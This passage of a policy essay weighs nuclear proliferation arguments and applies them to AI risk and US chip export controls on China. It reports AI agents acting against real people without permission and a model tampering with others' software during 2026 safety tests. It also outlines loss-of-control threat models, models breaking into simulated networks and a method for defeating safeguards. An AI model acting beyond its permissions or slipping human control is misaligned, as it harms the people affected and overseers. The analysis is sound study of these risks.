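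Another of Sagan's cases shows how a safety measure can create a new danger. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, the site of a radar station for detecting Soviet missiles. American bombers patrolled there partly so that a crew could report whether the station had been attacked. The bombs' conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have destroyed both the station and the aircraft monitoring it, and commanders might well have concluded that a war had begun.

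Sagan attributed the danger to the way organisations behave. Armed forces follow routines, protect their own interests and hide mistakes they should learn from. Some officers also favour attacking a rival before it grows stronger. Sagan expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear states where civilians have little control over the military. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, by Waltz and Sagan, describes Waltz's position as "more may be better" and Sagan's as "more will be worse". *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the contest unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

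### Waltz's reply: new holders become cautious

Kenneth Waltz, the other political scientist in that debate, accepted that the chance of nuclear use is above zero. But in an earlier paper, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) objected that his opponents listed dangers they could imagine without showing that those dangers were likely. The yearly chance p depends on how leaders behave, and he argued that the bomb changes their behaviour.

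Countries often start conventional wars because they expect to win with few losses or think they could survive a defeat. In a nuclear war, leaders cannot be sure that their country will survive. They don't need a precise estimate of the enemy's strength to see this, because losing even one or two cities would be too much. Waltz concluded that nuclear states avoid fighting for large gains and have little reason to fight for small ones. He expected this to hold for poor and unstable countries too. He argued that a very unstable government is unlikely to start a weapons programme, though a programme begun in calmer times might survive turmoil and produce a bomb. Even then, a faction in a civil war would have few useful targets for it.

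In terms of the formula, Waltz claims that p falls as n rises. For 25 countries to face the same 36% risk as nine, p would have to fall by nearly two-thirds, from 0.1% to 0.036%, for the older nuclear states as well as the new ones. Waltz could also say that the formula leaves out the conventional wars that the bomb prevents, and a full comparison would have to include them.

He also set conditions, including that each side's weapons be able to survive a surprise attack. Otherwise both sides would have a reason to strike first. A country may also be tempted to attack a hostile neighbour before the neighbour's bomb is ready. Waltz thought it fortunate that the bomb was spreading slowly, because rapid change is unsettling. His argument therefore gives little support to selling fuel-making plants to anyone who asks.

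Critics think Waltz relied on too many things going right. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his later work, describes his nuclear world as one of "safety nets beneath safety nets", in which a few well-placed warheads would quickly calm a conflict. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, then fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. The war stayed small, which supports Waltz, but the weapons had not prevented it.

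Waltz's argument is stronger about deliberate war than about accidents. Fear of retaliation can stop a leader from ordering an attack, but it cannot prevent an accident caused by faulty wiring. Deterrence also depends on the attacker being a state with cities to lose, so it offers little protection against a terrorist group that does not expect to survive.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because fissile material is so hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Even if only a small fraction of people wanted to destroy a city, in a large population that would be enough for many cities to be lost. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some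 grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global problems that need cooperation, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

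He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Many actors each do slight damage, which adds up to a disaster | Global warming of 15–20°C |
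| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users discover too late | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Of the dangers on Bostrom's list, type 1 depends most on the number of holders. Type 2b also needs many participants, but type 2a needs only two rivals and type 0 only a single laboratory. Limiting the spread of a technology would therefore do little about some of these dangers.

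In type 1, the danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years, because a single group would have to succeed only once. He thinks halting technology in general is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but sees more promise in narrower limits. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own DNA synthesis machines.

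### Why a small profit does not offset an irreversible loss

A government considering a sale must weigh a fairly certain profit against a small added chance of disaster. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the smallest economic loss that Bostrom counts as devastation, half of output for ten years, comes to more than $500 trillion. If a sale that earns $5 billion raises the chance of such a disaster by more than 1 in 100,000, the expected loss exceeds the profit, even without counting deaths. The seller keeps the profit while everyone shares the loss, so an unregulated firm will accept risks that the world as a whole would not.

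The gamble is worse because the harm could be irreversible. A government can learn from an ordinary mistake and change its policy, but nobody can learn from a disaster that ends civilisation. The risk also builds up over repeated sales. If each sale has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a disaster, a thousand sales have about a 63% chance of causing one, which would also wipe out the profits from earlier sales.

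A government could misuse this reasoning to forbid almost anything, since nearly every activity has some imaginable link to disaster. Bostrom himself says the danger from physics experiments appears negligible. The calculation also counts only the risk that the sale adds, which is small if a rival supplier would make the sale instead.

Rivalry can also override caution. In 1942 American scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% risk, with ten more years of study needed to settle the matter. The scientists would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

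### From bombs to AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that dual-use technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but that governments should limit it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI often falls into the second category.

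People who hold this view worry first about misuse. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite its limited expertise, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. An AI system could guide a similar group through making and spreading a pathogen, which, unlike sarin, would multiply by itself. Hackers could also attack power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years because the systems have to keep running.

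Hendrycks and his co-authors also fear that people will lose control of AI. Companies and armies could come to depend on AI systems so heavily that nobody can switch them off. Someone could deliberately release an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) without safeguards. Or AI systems could take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can supervise. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that governments in an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10%, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

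They propose three ways to keep dangerous AI from what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states:

- Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that name the chips and the recipient, officials would inspect data centres, and chips could check their own location and shut down after a forbidden move.
- Information security means protecting research secrets and model weights. Countries would also agree not to publish the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.
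- AI security means making finished models refuse dangerous requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and checking the identity of customers who need sensitive abilities.

The first measure limits who can build a powerful model, the second limits who can copy one, and the third limits what customers can do with it. All three are also relevant to loss of control, because a group with no powerful model cannot release one. But the danger also exists inside the leading companies, so the authors propose close monitoring and isolating AI systems from outside networks.

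They do not expect these measures to stop a superpower. They argue that keeping secrets from the best foreign intelligence services would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American AI companies rely. They expect superpowers to restrain one another mainly by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. They also hope China will secure its own chips, for the same reason the United States once paid to secure loose nuclear material in Russia.

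### What AI models could do by late 2026

The best public evidence on dangerous abilities concerns hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.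 GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test was somewhat easier for the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Results were more mixed in an earlier test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, Elite. AISI nevertheless said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI's *path to astra* says that one way for a model to earn that rating is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

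These abilities spread quickly. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission. AISI found in 2026 that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter gap held, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that the comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in ability.

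Criminals already use the cheaper models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The harm so far is real but well short of a catastrophe.

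It is also unclear how long attackers will keep their advantage. An NCSC official said in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Yet defenders are using AI to find and repair flaws at record rates. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Critics of restriction add that it can itself create fragility if it keeps useful tools from defenders.

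There is also some evidence on loss of control. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's permission. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without permission with software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. These incidents support Sagan's argument by showing that even a careful holder can have an accident, but they do not show that an AI system could escape human control for good.

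### Which steps carry over

The arithmetic applies to any dangerous technology, but the result depends greatly on who counts as a holder. Nuclear states are easy to count, but a holder of AI could be a company that trains a model, a group that downloads one or a customer who pays for access. If a million people had access to a dangerous model and each had a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years would be about 63%. With so many users, even very rare malice could lead to disaster, and the risk depends heavily on whether safeguards work.

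The comparison between chips and uranium is only partly sound. Both are physical, expensive and hard to make, so governments can restrict the supply. But a bomb uses up its fissile material, and a country that wants another has to make or buy more. Once someone has trained a model, others can copy it at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than the training needed. An attack costs $168, so a shortage of chips would hardly stop a single hacker, though it could limit how many attacks a group can run at once. Chip controls can therefore delay someone from training a dangerous model, but they do much less to limit its use once its weights are public.

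The other two measures also have weaknesses. Open-weight releases already bypass information security. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that some models have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get past their safeguards, but in February 2026 AISI described an automated method that defeats the best-defended systems. Illegal resellers also weaken identity checks.

Applied to AI, Waltz's reply is strongest for states that could identify and punish an attacker. It is weaker for criminals and terrorists, especially if AI makes attacks harder to trace, and it does not apply to an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes.

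The claim about the size of the disaster most needs evidence of its own. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon can do, whereas a break-in on a simulated network is several steps away from mass death. For biological weapons, someone would have to show that a model's advice lets an unskilled group make and spread a pathogen, and good scores on virology tests are not enough to show that. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe loss of control as the least understood of the threats. The case for restricting AI on these grounds therefore rests more on forecasts than the nuclear case did, although the forecasts about hacking have been coming true quickly.

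The argument also fits American chip policy imperfectly. It is mainly a reason to keep dangerous AI from additional holders, but China already trains powerful models, so denying it chips does not reduce the number of states with advanced AI. The controls could still slow AI's wider spread if they make the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish less capable, though the main official reason for the controls has been China's own military power.

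## Two views on keeping a lead over a rival: withhold or sell

American officials usually defend or attack the chip controls by comparing China's power with their own country's. Almost nobody in Washington disputes that the United States should stay ahead, but two camps disagree about how. One wants to withhold advanced chips so that China falls further behind. The other wants to sell China good chips, though not the best ones, so that American companies earn the money and Chinese companies keep depending on American suppliers.

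Some simple arithmetic shows what each camp has to prove. Suppose the United States has ten times China's computing power. A sale then raises China's by half, while the income from it pays for research that raises America's by 2%. The American lead falls from 10 to

10 × 1.02 / 1.5 = 6.8

Given figures like these, selling is a mistake. Supporters of selling must therefore also argue either that China would soon have made much of that computing power itself, or that American sales will hold back Chinese chipmakers in later years.

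### Trade with an adversary

The political scientist Joanne Gowa set out the general case for withholding in *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994). Trade makes two countries richer by letting each concentrate on what it produces best, which frees workers and money for other uses, including their armed forces. A company deciding whether to sell ignores this effect on its own country's safety. Gowa called the effect a security externality, after the economists' term for a side effect on third parties. Trade strengthens a country's own side if the partner is an ally, but strengthens the other side if the partner is an adversary. By this reasoning even soya beans matter slightly, but dual-use goods matter much more because the buyer's army can use them directly.

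The United States and its allies had acted on a similar idea since the start of the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, which eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. It kept three lists, for arms, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods. Members agreed not to sell listed goods to communist countries unless all the other members consented to an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

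A company's profit from a sale can be far smaller than the harm the sale causes. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled machines for milling submarine propellers, under a contract worth about $17 million. American officials said the machines helped Soviet submarines run more quietly and that restoring the U.S. Navy's ability to track them would cost billions of dollars. Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter, so the true damage is uncertain, but it could have been a small fraction of the official estimates and still have exceeded the contract price.

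CoCom's members did not always agree on who the adversary was. Britain abandoned the stricter embargo on China in 1957. In the 1980s the United States itself began letting China buy more advanced technology than the Soviet Union could, because China had become useful against Moscow. It stopped loosening the rules after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

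CoCom is an imperfect precedent for AI chip controls. It cost Western electronics companies little because they had never earned much from Soviet customers, but McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the chip controls. CoCom also gave allies a formal say, whereas the United States announced the 2022 chip controls alone and relied on the reach of its own law.

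In 1976, a Pentagon panel led by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments advised the government to guard manufacturing know-how and key production machines more closely than finished products, since a buyer uses up a product but can keep producing with a factory. Someone who accepts that advice today can favour selling chips to China and still oppose selling it the machines that make them.

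### "As large of a lead as possible"

For years after the Cold War, American policy aimed to keep a fixed technological lead over China. In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States could no longer aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and other foundational technologies.

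This went further than the legal text of the October rule, which BIS justified by citing weapons and surveillance. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says the "real cause" was a conclusion at the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. An exporter can in principle satisfy a government that worries about missile design by proving that the buyer makes video games, but no proof of civilian use will satisfy a government that wants the largest possible lead, because any large block of chips adds to the rival's capacity.

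Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the fullest version of the argument about computing power. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the only large American advantage. He thinks the United States can keep that advantage because American and allied controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can produce. He also notes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. If the United States sells chips, he argues, it gives up its one large lead and has to compete on the other inputs.

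He also argues that the need for chips keeps growing. By McGuire's figures, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. That rate turns a gap in computing power into a delay. If American developers have R times as much as Chinese ones, and both grow at the same rate, the Chinese reach each level later by

delay in years = ln R / ln 4.2

A tenfold gap amounts to a lead of about 19 months, and a twofold gap to about six, assuming both sides use their chips equally well. AI systems increasingly help to develop better AI systems, so progress may speed up. If the pace doubles, China is still 19 months behind, but the gap in ability is twice as wide because those months contain twice as much progress. A lead of the same length therefore matters more when AI is improving faster.

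Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that it might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it would have such AI at about the same time as the United States; otherwise, the United States and its allies might have it alone, at least for a while. He was unsure whether that lead would last, but thought it might if AI helped to build better AI. He said the aim of export controls was to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

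Amodei became blunter as the government loosened the rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. The comparison is a reply to people who count every sale of American technology as an American victory. But it exaggerates the danger, since a chip becomes dangerous only after many further steps, which the buyer may not take. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips.

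The main objection to all of this is that clever engineering can replace chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that hardware almost entirely determined computing power in the Cold War, so restrictions on early semiconductors worked. AI developers can now get better results from the same chips through more efficient algorithms and model designs. Although the controls had limited its computing power, DeepSeek released a strong model that was far cheaper than its American competitors'. The comment also points out that a country gains from AI by using it widely, which small, cheap models allow.

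Amodei had replied to part of this in 2025. He wrote that developers everywhere find such savings and generally spend them on training a more capable model, so a company with more chips still stays ahead. He thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what the normal rate of improvement would have produced. His reply works if savings reach everyone within months and if more computing power keeps producing better models. It does not answer the point about wide use, because a country can profit from AI that is some way behind the best.

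### Running faster

The case for selling is older than Nvidia's AI business. In *Trading with the Enemy* (2016), the political scientist Hugo Meijer describes two coalitions that fought over American export controls on China after the Cold War, which he calls the Control Hawks and the Run Faster coalition. The Hawks wanted broad restrictions because they saw China as a future military rival. The Run Faster coalition, which had allies in the Pentagon as well as in business, thought broad restrictions no longer worked because other countries would sell what America withheld. The American armed forces had also begun to buy more commercial electronics, so their advantage depended on companies that needed export income to pay for research. The coalition wanted the United States to protect a few critical military technologies and stay ahead in the rest by innovating.

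In 1995 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, an older measure of speed) to civilian buyers in China without an individual licence. By early 2002 the limit had risen to 190,000, about 27 times as high, because ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding it. American companies kept their lead, as the Run Faster coalition had promised. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2002 that China had narrowed the gap in chip manufacturing from seven to ten years in 1986 to two years or less. Sullivan changed the policy because of this record.

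Jensen Huang made the case for selling AI chips to China in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). His case has three parts, and each depends on a different assumption.

The most familiar part of the case for selling is that extra customers help to pay for the next generation of chips, which costs about the same to design however many the company sells. This is sound when Nvidia has chips to spare. But McGuire writes that the company can barely meet American demand, and a chip that an American buyer would have taken earns little or nothing extra when it goes to China. The January 2026 rule addresses this problem by requiring that sales to China not delay American orders.

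Huang's argument also relies on software. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools for its own chips. Moving to a competitor's chips means rewriting and retesting code, so customers tend to stay. Huang often says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If those researchers use CUDA, the models they publish will run best on American chips wherever people download them. This gives the United States influence only if Chinese companies cannot maintain a second version of their software for Chinese chips. Large companies can afford to do that, and they have a strong reason to do so if they fear that Washington will cut off supplies again.

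Chipmakers improve by making and selling chips, and a protected home market of China's size would give Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, the income and experience to compete worldwide. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in July 2025 that the United States should keep its best chips from China but sell it weaker ones, to deprive Huawei of that market. This assumes that Huawei could make more chips if it had more customers. McGuire thinks a shortage of good chipmaking machines limits Huawei's output. In that case, Huawei will sell every chip it can make regardless of what Nvidia does, and each chip Nvidia sells to China adds to the country's total.

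The aim of keeping Huawei small also conflicts with the aim of keeping China from catching up. Nvidia can keep Huawei small only by meeting most of the Chinese demand, which means sending China a great deal of computing power. Selling only a few chips does little harm but leaves most of the market to Huawei. Sellers can avoid this conflict only by finding a chip that is good enough to beat Huawei's but too weak to help China catch up, which gets harder as Huawei improves.

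Huang said in July 2025 that China's military would avoid American chips because the United States could cut off the supply at any time. Nvidia says that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but the Defense Department has identified several of Nvidia's largest Chinese customers as having military ties. Those ties do not prove that the military uses any particular chip, though an outsider would struggle to rule it out.

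### The H200 approval and the government's share

President Trump gave mainly economic reasons when he approved sales of the H200 in December 2025. He said they would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and he complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. He kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the deal. McGuire says fear of Huawei also influenced the decision, but he considers that fear mistaken. He expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, and calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Sullivan called the decision "nuts" and said China's leaders "can't believe their luck".

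The plan depended on Beijing wanting the chips. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. Within days of the H200 announcement, Sacks told Bloomberg that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Later events fit Sacks's explanation better. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but it seems willing to go short of computing power now to protect its own chipmakers, which undermines a policy of keeping China dependent. Its limits on imports also prevented the flood of chips that McGuire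 feared.

The government's 25% tariff on the sales raises separate problems. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, so the tariff would bring in about $600 million if customs valued the chips at their sale price. This is a small sum for the Treasury, and paying the government does not make a chip less useful to an army. In Gowa's terms, a charge could make sense if it equalled the harm to American security, because companies would then make only the sales worth more than that harm. But the rate is the same whoever the buyer is, and officials published no estimate of the harm. The tariff also takes money from the research budget that the sales are supposed to support, and gives the government a reason to approve more sales. Brookings notes that some commentators consider it an illegal licence fee.

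### The dispute inside the government

Export approvals outpaced shipments. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese-linked companies, out of more than 3.4 million requested in the same applications. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) takes these figures from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report. Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. The Defense Department has linked all three companies to the Chinese military.

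By then the sharpest argument within the administration concerned more advanced chips, which Chinese companies could access through foreign data centres. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his under-secretary Jeffrey Kessler opposed most of the other departments involved. Drawing on interviews with six senior sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips in May, in August and on 5 November, and that the Commerce Department did not carry it out. At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, favoured new controls, as did Elon Musk, whom Trump telephoned. Lutnick warned that controls would "start a trade war with China", and the others answered that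 China was already doing what he feared. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over the delay.

Bessent made the disagreement public on 13 November. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, quote him as saying Trump had made it "very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s". That was an odd description of the policy, because Trump himself had approved the H200, which processes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. On 20 November, days after the new rule on remote access, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. So even the cabinet's leading critic of the Commerce Department accepted selling some chips. He and Lutnick disagreed about which chips to sell and how hard to pursue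 companies that got around the rules.

Trump treated the matter largely as one of diplomacy. On 16 November he said that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and he called both views acceptable, according to AsiaOne. Diplomacy is a separate issue from dependence, because a president might hold back controls to protect a trade truce even if he thought that every chip sold helped China catch up. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

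The scandal over Huang's ties to a Megaspeed employee helped the supporters of controls. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that it called the argument for selling into question, because Huang and his company had been its main advocates. The scandal is a good reason to distrust a seller's assurances about where chips end up, but it isn't evidence of whether sales slow Huawei. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, without giving a reason, and it included no further sales of them in its guidance to investors.

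Congress has leaned towards withholding, with support from both parties. In September Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of handing China the technology to win the AI race. The White House replied that it ran "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) covers the exchange and describes industry groups lobbying hard against the chip bills, with Anthropic a notable exception. A trade association whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google wrote in a letter that a law requiring chips to report their location would make foreign customers distrust American products. This applies the Run Faster argument to reputation, since customers who fear American control may buy elsewhere.

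On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of these bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The act would put the limit Trump set in 2025 into law for that period.

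### Whether the answer depends on superintelligence

Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman suggested in January 2026 that the right policy depends on how fast AI will improve. In their view, if AI is heading for superintelligence, systems that far surpass humans at every mental task, and rivals would find such systems hard to copy, the United States should tighten controls as far as it can enforce them. The Brookings commentary, published a month later, accepts this framework but favors the opposite policy. It says that scaling, or improving models with more data and computing power, "seems to have hit a wall". It adds that models were becoming interchangeable and that the Chinese company Zhipu had built one with similar coding ability on Chinese chips alone. The commentary concludes that without a race to superintelligence, strict controls mainly push American companies out of the largest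 chip market.

AI results in the following months counted against the claim of a plateau. In the British hacking tests described above, models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably breaking into a much harder one within eight months. An older OpenAI model had failed on the harder network, so the models were not interchangeable either. A country one generation behind would have lacked an ability that the leader had.

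The results show rapid progress in hacking, which is far from superiority at every mental task. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from extra computing power rather than better methods. Someone could therefore accept that progress hasn't plateaued and still argue that chips matter less than they did. But the commentary's conclusion has lost its main support, because under its own framework controls should be tighter when progress is fast and a lead is hard to copy. Copying does seem fairly quick at present, since AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind the leading models at hacking.

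The framework also leaves out weapons design and military intelligence, which can benefit from AI well short of superintelligence. BIS relied on uses like these to justify its 2022 controls. If AI progress plateaued, a lead would be less valuable, but a rival could still use the chips for military purposes. Even if progress is fast, the United States loses both the sales and the lead if Chinese developers can smuggle, rent or make enough chips.

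### The facts in dispute

The two camps make different assumptions about the following questions, most of which evidence could help to settle.

| Question | Case for withholding | Case for selling |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power can China get without legal American sales? | Much less than it needs | Enough to stay competitive |
| How far does progress in AI depend on computing power? | Heavily, and the need keeps growing | Less and less, as methods improve |
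| What limits Huawei's output? | A shortage of chipmaking machines | A shortage of customers and income |
| Will Chinese companies stay with American chips if they can buy them? | No, because Beijing will replace them anyway | Yes, because changing software is costly |
| Do sales to China increase American research? | Hardly, because other buyers want the chips | Yes, because China is a very large market |
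| Do commercial chip sales help the Chinese military? | Yes, because civilian companies work with it | Very little, because it avoids foreign chips |
| Can a lead of a year or two become lasting? | Possibly, if AI speeds up its own development | Probably not, because rivals copy quickly |

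## The view that society should prepare for spread instead of preventing it

Supporters and opponents of selling AI chips to China both want to preserve an American lead. That lead does little to stop a criminal who downloads a free model, and some writers think governments put too much effort into deciding who may have AI. They would rather prepare hospitals, power companies and software makers for a time when dangerous AI capabilities are common. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They proposed it as a complement to restriction, which they expected to get harder as more companies learned to build advanced AI. Others have since argued that restriction is the wrong main tool.

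### Denial buys time

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say about misuse, including that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she rejects their remedy because of how AI gets cheaper.

Training the most advanced model costs more every year, but matching an older model costs less as methods and chips improve. Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets for policy. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, which need huge clusters of chips that a government can find and count. A fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Preventing misuse requires this second kind of target, but more people can afford a model with that ability each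 year.

Suppose the cost of reaching some ability falls by a factor of k each year, and controls make computing power m times as expensive for the people they target. The controls then delay those people by

delay in years = ln m / ln k

If costs fall to a third of their previous level each year (k = 3), doubling the price of computing power delays spread by about seven and a half months, and a tenfold increase delays it by about 25 months. These figures are only illustrative, but the delay is finite for any steady fall in costs. It also ends at once if somebody publishes the weights of a model with the ability.

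Toner writes that an AI task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to an imagined world, unlike ours, in which bomb-makers needed less uranium every year. Inspectors there could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

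AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that a supplier cartel works only if its members control an input that nobody can get without them. It argues that AI has no such input, since smugglers move chips and Chinese companies may learn to make them. On this view, export controls give a country limited time, which it must decide how to use.

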